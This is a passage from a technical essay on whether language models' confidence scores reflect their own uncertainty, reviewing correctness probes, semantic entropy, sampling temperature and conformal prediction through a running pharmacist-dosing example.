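As with a learned calibrator, the engineer needs thousands of the model's answers, marked right or wrong. The engineer then chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

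$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \ln s_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-s_i)\big] + \lambda \sum_k w_k^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first part is log loss. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual examples.

Platt scaling uses the same logistic formula as a probe, but its only input is the raw score. A probe with 4,096 inputs produces a new ranking of the answers, and its training labels, which mark each answer right or wrong, determine how much each input counts. The scale of a probe's score therefore comes from outside the model, and part of the ranking may too.

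Probes of this kind predict errors, and *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests them on financial questions, takes this as given. But the size of the effect is easy to overstate. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that activations at the first token of the answer predict correctness with about 75% accuracy across six models. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, the classifier was right 75.9% of the time, but always predicting a correct answer would have scored 69.9%. The classifier's AUROC was 0.647, compared with 0.783 for the confidence the model stated after answering. For the older Llama 2 13B, the activations did better than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.631 compared with 0.512.

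The choice of training answers also affects what a probe learns. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes two risks, though it didn't test either. If the engineer makes up the wrong answers, the model will usually assign them low probability, and the probe may learn to detect improbable text. If the engineer takes one answer per question from the model, most right answers will be to questions it knows and most wrong ones to questions it doesn't. The probe may then learn to recognise which questions the model knows, but not how to tell right and wrong answers to the same question apart. *Inside-Out* therefore trains its probe on right and wrong answers to questions that the model mostly knows.

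### Two ways to reach 0.70

Suppose the activations for the pharmacist's question include one number that rises when the model retrieves a stored fact about the drug, and another that rises whenever a question concerns children's doses. The company's record shows that the model gets 70% of questions about children's doses right. A probe could reach 0.70 from the retrieval number, and it would then be reading something close to the model's confidence. It could also reach 0.70 from the topic number, by learning from the marks how often the model is right on that topic. In that case, the probe would be using the activations only to identify the topic, which it could have done from the question's text.

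Sion (2026) ran into a similar problem in *Before the Choice* when studying whether models represent routes they don't take. A probe could find the untaken route by identifying the chosen one and eliminating it. When Sion designed the task so that elimination no longer worked, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, close to chance.

A successful probe can therefore support three different verdicts:

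- **Decodable:** someone can predict from the activations whether the answer is right.
- **Specific to this model:** the activations contain information about the model's success that another model's activations on the same question lack.
- **Used by this model:** the information affects what the model does.

A probe's high accuracy on new questions shows only that correctness can be decoded from the model's activations. Further tests are needed to show whether the model uses this information and whether the information reflects gaps in that particular model's knowledge. Either could be true without the other. A model might act on a signal of difficulty that every model shares, or it might encode information about its own gaps that has no effect on its behaviour.

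### Control tasks and the size of the probe

Linguists who study neural networks faced this question first. Their probes could identify parts of speech from activations with over 97% accuracy, but it was unclear whether the network had learned the grammar or the probe had learned it from the labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on a meaningless control task. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label, so that "ran", say, always gets label 17, and a probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

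| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the meaningless one, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the network. Shrinking the hidden layer, penalising large weights and training on fewer examples all improved selectivity at some settings. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, did not reliably improve it. A probe as large as a language model could recover the question from the activations and answer it itself, which would make it a learned calibrator that reads its text from activations.

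Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, later found a flaw in this reasoning. If only the probe can learn random labels, its accuracy on them shouldn't depend on which network it is trained on. But when they repeated the control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights, accuracy was lower on the copy, falling from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with hidden layers. Some networks make individual words easier to identify, which makes it easier to memorise their labels. Low selectivity may therefore reflect the network as well as the probe.

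Control tasks also address only part of the problem with correctness probes. They detect memorising, which can't help a probe much on questions it has never seen. The greater worry is that the probe learns something true and general, such as that the model is weak on children's doses, and computes its own confidence from that. Keeping the probe small doesn't prevent this, because a linear probe can easily identify a question's topic.

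### How much comes from the question?

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured this in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* by predicting Llama 3 8B's errors without using Llama. They passed each question to a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which can represent a question's topic and form but stores few facts, and trained a classifier on the encoder's output. Across six datasets, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83.

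Some of the patterns a classifier could exploit are artefacts of the datasets. A model that guesses on yes/no questions will be right about half the time, so a classifier can raise its AUROC just by recognising yes/no questions. Some questions also have several right answers, but the dataset lists only one. If the only listed field for Daniel Bernoulli is physics, a model that says "mathematics" is marked wrong, and the classifier can learn that answers to this type of question tend to be marked wrong.

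Seo and colleagues then divided the data so that the probe's training and test questions came from different subject areas:

| Dataset and test | Probe on Llama's activations | Encoder that never sees Llama | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subjects | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| Explain, same subjects | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

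The probe lost much of its advantage over chance when the subjects changed, so it must have relied heavily on them. On ParaRel's new subjects, a score based only on Llama's token probabilities, with Llama told to answer in one word, reached 0.731, slightly better than the probe.

Seo and colleagues treat the remaining difference as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This is generous, because AUROC isn't additive. Such a small encoder also probably misses subtler features of a question that any large model would represent, so some of the 0.128 could come from Llama's better understanding of the question. A fairer comparison would use another model of about Llama's size.

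### Recall, truth and the model's own judgement

Even when a probe picks up something about the model, it may be detecting recall rather than whether the answer is right. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned. A model asked where the obscure Brenda Johnston was born may produce a plausible city. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is also wrong, but it draws on a strong association between the two.

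Cheang and colleagues separated these errors by experiment. They stopped information about the subject from reaching the position where the model produces its answer, and measured how much its output probabilities changed. If they changed by more than the average for right answers, the error counted as associated, and otherwise as unassociated. Of 12,293 responses from Llama 3 8B, 3,506 were right, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors. They then tested how well several methods could separate each kind of error from right answers:

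| Method | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probe did, without any information from the model. They indicate who is famous, and models tend to know about famous people. The probe was much weaker on associated errors, although 0.69 is well above chance, so "recall rather than truth" is a little too strong. Associated errors also resemble right answers partly because the sorting rule selected errors that depend on the subject, as right answers do. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found the same resemblance when they disrupted other parts of the computation.

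Whether a model recalls a fact depends on what it has learned, so a recall signal can come from the model itself. But the pharmacist needs to know whether the answer is right, and a recall signal doesn't measure that. If the model strongly associates a drug with the wrong dose, the probe may score that answer as highly as a right one. Such associated errors are more common with well-known subjects. Among Cheang and colleagues' most popular subjects, 14% of responses were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors.

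Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, offers more direct evidence that probes can read a model's confidence. Right answers are usually also the ones that a model believes are right, so a probe trained on correctness might be detecting the belief. Lu separated the two in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters:

1. Each model answered maths and film questions eight times, and Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer.
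2. Lu chose one of each and recorded the activations at the end of the answer.
3. The model was then asked whether it believed the answer, and Lu kept only pairs for which it gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 both times.
4. Lu subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right ones. The result is a direction that works like a simple probe's weights.
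5. Lu applied the direction from one subject to answers in the other, looking only at wrong answers that the model endorsed and right answers that it rejected.

In all eight comparisons, the direction scored the wrong answers the model endorsed higher than the right answers it rejected, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87 for that ordering. If the direction tracked correctness, it would have scored the right answers higher. It followed the model's judgement even though Lu had used only correctness to construct it. Question difficulty can't explain this, because every question contributed one right and one wrong answer. A further analysis found the same pattern after allowing for the answers' length and probability.

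These were selected cases in which the model was confident and its answers varied, so they don't show how often ordinary probes go wrong. A probe fitted to the subject it will be used on might also find a signal of correctness that Lu's averages missed. Lu adds that the signal may reflect the model's commitment to the answer it just gave, which isn't quite the same as an estimate that the answer is right.

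If Lu's interpretation holds, a probe's lower reliability could be a sign that its score is closer to the model's own confidence, because a probe that reads that confidence will also give high scores to wrong answers in which the model is confident. A score based on the question's topic has less claim to be the model's own confidence, but it could still warn the pharmacist about a kind of question on which the model is often confidently wrong.

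### Probes on another model's activations

Lu's result doesn't show that the signal is specific to each model, since an answer that looks right to one model may look right to others. To check whether it is, Ashuach and colleagues repeated the substitution test on activations instead of text. They used three models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) and five datasets, three on factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two on mathematics (MATH and GSM1K).

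To predict Llama's errors, for example, Ashuach and colleagues trained one probe on Llama's activations and others on the activations of Qwen, Gemma and a text-embedding model reading the same questions. Every probe was trained on the same labels, which recorded whether Llama's answers were correct. The researchers took the activations from the last token of each question, before any answer, and averaged the AUROC over several layers.

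On the ordinary test sets, probes trained on a model's own activations had no general advantage in predicting its errors over probes trained on other models' activations. In mathematics, the other models' probes did as well for every model. On factual questions, they did as well for Llama and Qwen but not for Gemma. But Gemma's activations were also the best outside predictor of the other models' errors in most factual cases, so they probably just represent questions better.

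The models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, and Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this agreement was masking a difference. With so much agreement, a signal of Gemma's own success would usually predict Llama's too, and an ordinary test can't be used to distinguish such a signal from information about Llama.

They therefore scored the probes again on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They didn't retrain the probes, because Llama fails whenever Gemma succeeds on these questions, so a probe could have learned to reverse Gemma's signal. The self-probe now had a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but no significant advantage in mathematics. The table gives the differences in AUROC from a follow-up that added the larger Qwen-3-32B as another outsider. In that follow-up,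 seven of the nine factual differences remained significant.

| Model whose errors the probes predict | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 |

Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%, meaning the share of the outsider's distance from a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

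$$\frac{\text{self} - \text{outsider}}{1 - \text{outsider}}$$

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference of 0.034 is 6.8% of the distance from the outsider's AUROC to a perfect 1. That distance is therefore about 0.50, which puts the outsider's AUROC at about 0.50 and Gemma's own at about 0.53. The same calculation puts the self-probes in the nine factual cases between roughly 0.50 and 0.57, or about 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layer instead of the average. On the questions where information about a particular model matters most, probes on its own activations do only slightly better than chance.

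### Is the advantage really self-knowledge?

General quality can't explain the advantage, because each of the three models had it when the probes were predicting its errors. Ashuach and colleagues also consider whether questions that divide the models are harder in a way that favours self-probes. They reply that extra difficulty should hurt all the probes equally, but the other models' probes were hurt more.

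That reply doesn't rule out a bias in the test. Suppose Gemma's activations contain information about Gemma's particular strengths, but Llama's contain nothing comparable about Llama. A probe trained to predict Llama's errors from Gemma's activations will learn to rely on Gemma's signal, since the two models usually succeed on the same questions. On the questions where they differ, that signal leads to wrong predictions and can push the probe's AUROC below 0.50. A probe trained on Llama's own activations could then score higher while performing only at chance. This bias can't explain the whole result, since it assumes that Gemma's activations contain information specific to Gemma. But it means that an advantage for one model's self-probe doesn't prove that this model's activations contain the information. The possibility is hard to dismiss because several self-probes scored so close to 0.50.

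The researchers suggest that the factual signal reflects each model's success in retrieving a memory. The advantage is absent in the early layers and becomes reliable about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, where other research places the recall of facts. They also replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, beginning "This text discusses…", and trained probes on the resulting activations. These probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance on the factual datasets. Much of what the probes detect is therefore familiarity with the things mentioned, which fits Cheang and colleagues' account. But that familiarity depends partly on how well known those things are to the public, as the page views showed, and partly on what each model has learned.

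The mathematical result covers only activations from before the models began working on a problem. The models could then write up to 2,048 tokens of working before giving an answer, and the earlier activations may not show whether they would make a mistake along the way. Activations from the middle of the working might contain signals specific to the model, which this experiment couldn't have detected. The GSM1K results are also imprecise, since each pair of models differed on only 142 to 216 questions. Each pair differed on more than 2,500 MATH questions, so the finding of no advantage on MATH is better supported.

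Probes can clearly decode whether these models' answers are correct, but only a small part of the signal seems specific to the model, and only on factual questions. As with text-based calibrators, this doesn't mean that the rest of the signal came from outside the model.

### Removing what the probe found

A model might not use any of this information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a way to find out, which is to delete the information and see what changes. They train a linear probe for some property and then remove the direction it relies on from the activations:

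$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

Since $w \cdot h'$ is zero, that probe gives every input the same score. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so they train one on $h'$, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. The rest of the network then runs on the altered activations.

They tried this on BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. Before any removal, it predicted about 94% of words correctly.

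| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes could decode both properties, but only the part of speech mattered for predicting words. Removing random directions is a necessary control, because deleting 585 directions, the number removed for parts of speech, damages the network whatever those directions represent. As a second check, they gave the network the correct part of speech again and retrained its later layers, and its accuracy recovered to 92.7%. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property worsened word prediction.

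A null result is limited evidence too, because the network may have used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers, or may hold them in a form that linear probes can't find. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing the phrase-boundary information did lower accuracy, though by less than one percentage point.

Neither Ashuach and colleagues nor Lu altered the activations along the directions they found, and both name such experiments as a next step. The closest test in this group is by Cheang and colleagues, who tried to train Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that would produce such errors, but also 29.5% of the questions it would have got right. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions that would produce them. This suggests that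 a model can learn to act on a signal that probes find easily, but not that it did so before training.

Amnesic probing of confidence would also need to measure the right behaviour. If the company removed the probe's directions and the model began giving more wrong doses, the removal might have deleted knowledge about drugs along with any confidence. Better evidence would be a model that gave the same doses as before but stopped hedging, declining or looking things up when it was likely to be wrong. Activation steering can also test whether a direction affects this behaviour, by pushing the activations along the direction instead of removing it.

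## Does variation among sampled answers measure the model's uncertainty?

A probe needs the model's activations and thousands of marked answers. Someone who has neither can still ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. The pharmacist's model seems sure if it gives the same dose every time, and seems to be guessing if it gives four different doses. This check doesn't require anyone to know the right dose, so the resulting score seems to depend less on outside information than one fitted to a record of right and wrong answers.

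### Semantic entropy

Comparing the answers word for word would exaggerate the disagreement, because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to deal with this, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. It works as follows:

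1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. A second model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each entails the other, given the question.
3. The probabilities of the answers in each group are summed to give $p(c)$, the probability of meaning $c$. If the provider hides the probabilities, the group's share of the samples serves instead.
4. The score is the entropy of the groups:

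$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$$

Suppose the pharmacist asks for a drug's maximum daily dose and collects ten answers. Six mean 40 mg, three mean 60 mg and one means 80 mg. With these shares as probabilities, the semantic entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings.

This spread does help predict errors. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping and 0.687 for a probe trained on marked answers. They conclude that models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier work suggested, but are unaware that they know it. The information comes from the model, but the model has little access to it, because when it writes "40 mg" for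 the sixth time, it has no record of the three times it wrote "60 mg".

### What the experimenter supplies

Several choices that affect the score come from outside the model, starting with the sampling temperature. If a single token decides the dose, a temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Treating the 6/3/1 split as the model's exact probabilities at a temperature of 1, the other settings would give:

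| Temperature | 40 mg | 60 mg | 80 mg | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.04 |

Researchers have used several of these settings. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, and Hobelsberger and colleagues at 0.7. Kuhn and colleagues found that entropy at 0.5 best predicted which answers were wrong. Anyone who adopts 0.5 for that reason is using answers marked right or wrong after all, much as an engineer does when fitting a temperature to correct a score.

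Temperature can even change which answer is the most common. Suppose a model can start a reply that ends in "40 mg" in six ways, each with a probability of 0.1, but can start each other reply in only one way. The six openings have a combined probability of 0.6. At a temperature of 0.5, this falls to 0.375, while "60 mg" gets 0.5625. Temperature acts on tokens, so lowering it puts an answer with many phrasings at a disadvantage. Mattei and Loureiro also dispute the common claim that a higher temperature makes a language model's text more varied.

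The sampling rule also affects the entropy. Many programs draw only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the 80 mg answer would never appear and the entropy would fall to 0.64. With a threshold of 0.5, every answer would be 40 mg and the entropy would be 0.

With few samples, the result depends partly on chance. An answer with a probability of 0.1 has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten samples and a 59% chance of not appearing in five, the number Hobelsberger and colleagues usually drew. They also averaged the similarity of every pair of answers instead of taking the share of the largest group. In the pharmacist's example, 18 of the 45 pairs agree, which gives 0.40, while the largest group's share is 0.60. Neither figure is necessarily the probability that 40 mg is right.

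Finally, the second model determines which answers count as meaning the same. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model trained to recognise entailment, and its output matched their own judgements on 92.7% of the TriviaQA answers they checked. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5. In one of their examples, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups because the year doesn't entail the day, so it classed the model as uncertain. If two of the pharmacist's six answers had said "20 mg twice a day", the same rule would have separated them from "40 mg a day" and raised the entropy from 0.90 to 1.28.

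*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared three grouping methods with a human rater. On questions where the rater thought all the answers meant the same thing, the methods matched the rater's judgment on only 79% to 89% of answer pairs. Some of the measured disagreement among answers therefore came from the grouping methods.

### Is a temperature of 1 special?

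Keeling and Street argue that a signal the user can adjust so easily can't reliably indicate credence. If a model has credences, they are presumably encoded in its weights, which stay the same when someone changes the temperature. So raising the temperature from 1 to 2 can't make the pharmacist's model less sure of 40 mg.

They also reply that developers typically train language models at a temperature of 1, so 1 is a principled choice and the other rows of the table are distortions of it. The matching sampling rule is to draw from the whole vocabulary, with each token's chance equal to its probability. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 but excluded unlikely tokens, so they met only half of this standard.

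Even with the distortions removed, it is unclear why the frequency of an answer should equal a degree of belief in it. Keeling and Street say that nobody has given a positive reason to think it does. The doubt is serious, because people don't usually give answers in proportion to their confidence. A pharmacist who was 60% sure that the right dose was 40 mg would write "40 mg" on all ten copies of an exam paper, not on six of them.

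Answers can also vary for reasons other than uncertainty. When Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 regenerate sentences in a biography, one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. These differences in topic needn't mean that GPT-4 was uncertain about the facts. The researchers avoided the problem by turning each claim into specific questions and sampling answers to those.

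*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* takes incompatible sampled answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief. On that reading, the 6/3/1 split doesn't show a credence of 0.6 in 40 mg, because the model has no credence about the dose. According to *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024), semantic entropy measures only the randomness in the output of one fixed model, and measuring uncertainty due to limited knowledge would require comparing many versions of the model that the training data support.

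In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) similarly point out that a model can strongly favour one answer because the evidence supports it, or because fine-tuning happened to settle on it. They therefore fine-tune several versions of a model on the same data and accept an answer only if its lowest probability across the versions is higher than every other answer's highest. This can expose uncertainty that sampling one version would miss. But it's hard to call it that version's own uncertainty, since each version might consistently give the same answer and disagree only with the other versions.

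The best candidate for a reason to think that this variation measures the model's uncertainty comes from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled answers at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the confidence score. For base models, which have had only the initial training on text, these scores were well calibrated as long as the model answered in a word or a sentence.

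Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation with a badly calibrated model. Suppose that, on many questions, the model's most common answer makes up 70% of its sampled answers but is right on only 60% of the questions. The model could lower its training loss by making every phrasing of that answer slightly less likely on those questions. Training should already have found such an easy improvement, provided the network can learn it. To make the change, the network needs information about which answer it is likely to give, and how likely, before it writes the first word. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that calibration is equivalent to having no improvements of this kind left, but they have only partial proofs for the other steps.

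This is a reason to expect the frequencies to be accurate, and it suggests that the network represents them in some form. But it only partly closes the gap that Keeling and Street identified, because the network has to predict its own answers, which is different from having a degree of belief about the drug.

### What chat training changes

Most people use models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. This training often includes reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of accurate probabilities. If 40 mg is right 60% of the time and only right answers are rewarded, the model earns the most reward by saying "40 mg" every time. The sampling temperature may still be 1, but this stage of training doesn't reward the model for keeping its probabilities in line with how often it is right.

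Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were no longer reliably calibrated by their method. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Instruction tuning raised ECE by an average of 13.1 percentage points, and adding the chat template, the standard formatting that marks who is speaking, raised it by another 2.7. The two changes also improved accuracy, by 3.7 and 1.1 points respectively.

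Chat training may have changed the model's credences, in which case sampling at temperature 1 could still measure them, and the model would have become overconfident, as people sometimes do. Or the training may have taught the model to give its best guess every time while remaining as unsure as before, like the pharmacist with the exam papers. Ten answers of "40 mg" are consistent with both possibilities. A temperature of 1 is still less arbitrary than 0.7, but for a chat model there is much less reason to treat the frequencies as degrees of belief.

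Step-by-step reasoning causes a separate problem, which Nakkiran and colleagues observed even in base models. A model that reasons through a question may be unable to predict its answer before it starts, so their explanation for calibration no longer applies. The spread of its final answers may then show how often its reasoning goes wrong, which it could not have predicted.

### Ten identical wrong answers

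If all ten sampled answers are 60 mg and the right dose is 40 mg, semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten were right. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan et al., 2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the questions with unanimous answers were answered incorrectly. Among such questions, semantic entropy can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Ma and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty from the logits themselves. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 5 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 15 and 11. Their score assigns more confidence to the larger pair, on the theory that high logits indicate familiar material. On questions where the sampled answers were unanimous, it reached AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67 for two models, so the network contains some information about its errors even when its answers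 all agree. But adding 10 to every logit would leave every token's probability unchanged, so the overall logit level, which this score takes into account, has no direct effect on what the model writes. This information could count as the model's own in the sense that it comes from the network, even if the model doesn't use it to answer.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that a model could answer. They kept questions that it got right six times out of six, then changed the surrounding prompt in harmless ways. Llama 3.1 8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and accurate. Models made 9% to 43% of such errors with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. For Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by semantic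 entropy, the share was 11% for the base model and 23% for the instruction-tuned one.

The largest gap between semantic entropy and probes appears on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on four models. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.60, while probes reached 0.80 to 0.94. For Qwen2-7B, the scores were 0.58 and 0.94.

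The comparison may be unfair to semantic entropy. Cho and colleagues gave the models ready-made right and wrong answers to each question and trained the probes to tell them apart, but semantic entropy normally produces one score per question, so it can't distinguish two answers to the same question. The probes' advantage also depended on the dataset. On three ordinary question sets, P(True), which, like semantic entropy, uses only the model's output, scored 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2-7B, about as well as a simple classifier trained on the model's activations.

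### A bad measure of error or a bad measure of doubt?

Semantic entropy clearly misses many errors. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and say they designed it only for arbitrary errors, where the answer changes with the random seed. In one of their examples, a model sometimes gives the right target for a cancer drug and sometimes a similar wrong one. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a misconception.

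Semantic entropy can miss a model's errors and still measure its uncertainty correctly. If a model has wrongly learned that the maximum dose is 60 mg and is sure of it, an entropy of 0 is accurate. Cho and colleagues make a similar point about TruthfulQA, saying that signals from the output reflect what the model believes, not whether the belief is correct. A low AUROC on TruthfulQA therefore doesn't rule out that semantic entropy is a good measure of the model's own confidence.

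The probes' success doesn't show that the model has hidden uncertainty either. Cho and colleagues trained the probes on which answers were right, so the probes may have learned to recognise misconceptions that the model accepts. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA also transferred poorly, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. Probes that detected a general uncertainty in the model should have transferred better.

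The errors that Simhi and colleagues studied are harder to classify. A model that answers "polar bear" six times and then confidently answers "Arctic fox" after a small change to the prompt doesn't have a settled misconception. Sampling with one prompt would suggest certainty, but sampling across several would show disagreement. Semantic entropy may therefore miss real doubt in these cases, though the model's credence might also change with the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending their method by rephrasing the question, which would catch some of these cases but require someone to decide which rephrasings count.

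## What does a conformal guarantee say about the model?

Conformal prediction can turn any of the scores discussed so far, including token probabilities, probe outputs and the frequencies of sampled answers, into a guarantee that holds even if the score is poor. The pharmacist might see "B or C (90% guaranteed)" instead of "B (70% confident)".

### Ninety-nine old questions and one new one

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs questions with known answers that played no part in training the model. Suppose the company has 99 four-option questions of this kind and wants its answer sets to miss the right option at most 10% of the time. It takes three steps:

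1. For each of the 99 questions, compute a score for the right option that is high when the model considers that option unlikely. A common choice is 1 minus the model's probability for it.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. With $n$ questions and an error target of $\alpha$, the general rule is to multiply $n+1$ by $1-\alpha$ and round up, and here 100 × 0.9 = 90.
3. For a new question, compute the score of every option and keep those that don't exceed the threshold.

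If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the company keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. A question with option probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 then gets a set of two. Writing $C(X)$ for the set given to a new question $X$ and $Y$ for its right option, the guarantee is

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \geq 1-\alpha$$

The proof assumes that the new question is exchangeable with the old ones, which means that every ordering of the 100 questions is equally likely. The right option for the new question also has a score, although nobody knows which option it is. That score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted. If there are no ties, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case it doesn't exceed the threshold, so the right option is in the set.

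This argument does not depend on how good the model is. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, describes the method as free of any assumptions about the model. The argument does require exchangeability, which fails if the company calibrates on exam questions and pharmacists then ask about patients.

The 90% is also an average over the calibration questions that the company might have drawn. Coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, varies from one draw to another, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a formula for how much. With 99 calibration questions, the standard deviation of coverage is about 3 percentage points. With 1,000, coverage usually falls between 88% and 92%.

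### Random scores pass too

Suppose the company ignores its model and scores every option at random. By the same argument, each option has a 90% chance of staying in the set, whether it is right or wrong. The sets therefore contain the right option 90% of the time and 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 options on average.

Better scores achieve the same coverage with smaller sets. Take a model whose first choice is right on 70% of questions and whose second choice is right on another 20%. With plenty of calibration questions, the results would be:

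| Information in the scores | Options kept on average | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 90% |
| The model's first choice | 3.0 | 90% |
| Its first and second choices | 2.0 | 90% |
| Both choices, and which half of the questions are easy | 1.5 | 90% |

In the second row, the procedure always keeps the first choice and keeps each of the other options two-thirds of the time. In the last row, the first choice is always right on the easy half, so the procedure keeps one option there and two on the rest.

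The average size of the sets gives some indication of how informative the model's scores are, but coverage gives none because it is the same in every row. Variation in size is harder to interpret because it occurs even with random scores, which would keep all four options on about 66% of questions, three on 29% and two on most of the others. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore recommend checking whether the larger sets occur on the harder questions.

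They also describe set size as an indicator of the model's certainty. This is true only if the score comes from the model. *Prune 'n Predict* (Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal sets to remove unlikely options from a question before asking a language model again, which improved accuracy. It notes that the scores for the first step could come from a different language model, or from a method that uses no language model. A small set would then reflect the certainty of something other than the model that answers.

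Even when the score comes from the model, the threshold depends on the model's past performance. Suppose the pharmacist's model gave its first choice a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three options 0.01 on every question, and was right 70% of the time. The 90th smallest score would be 0.99, so the procedure would keep every option with a probability of at least 0.01. The conformal set would then include all four options, even though the model gave B a probability of 0.97.

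### Guarantees for free text

Open questions don't come with a list of options, so researchers have to build the sets another way, such as by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and keeping the groups that score well enough. The guarantee is then that the set contains at least one acceptable answer.

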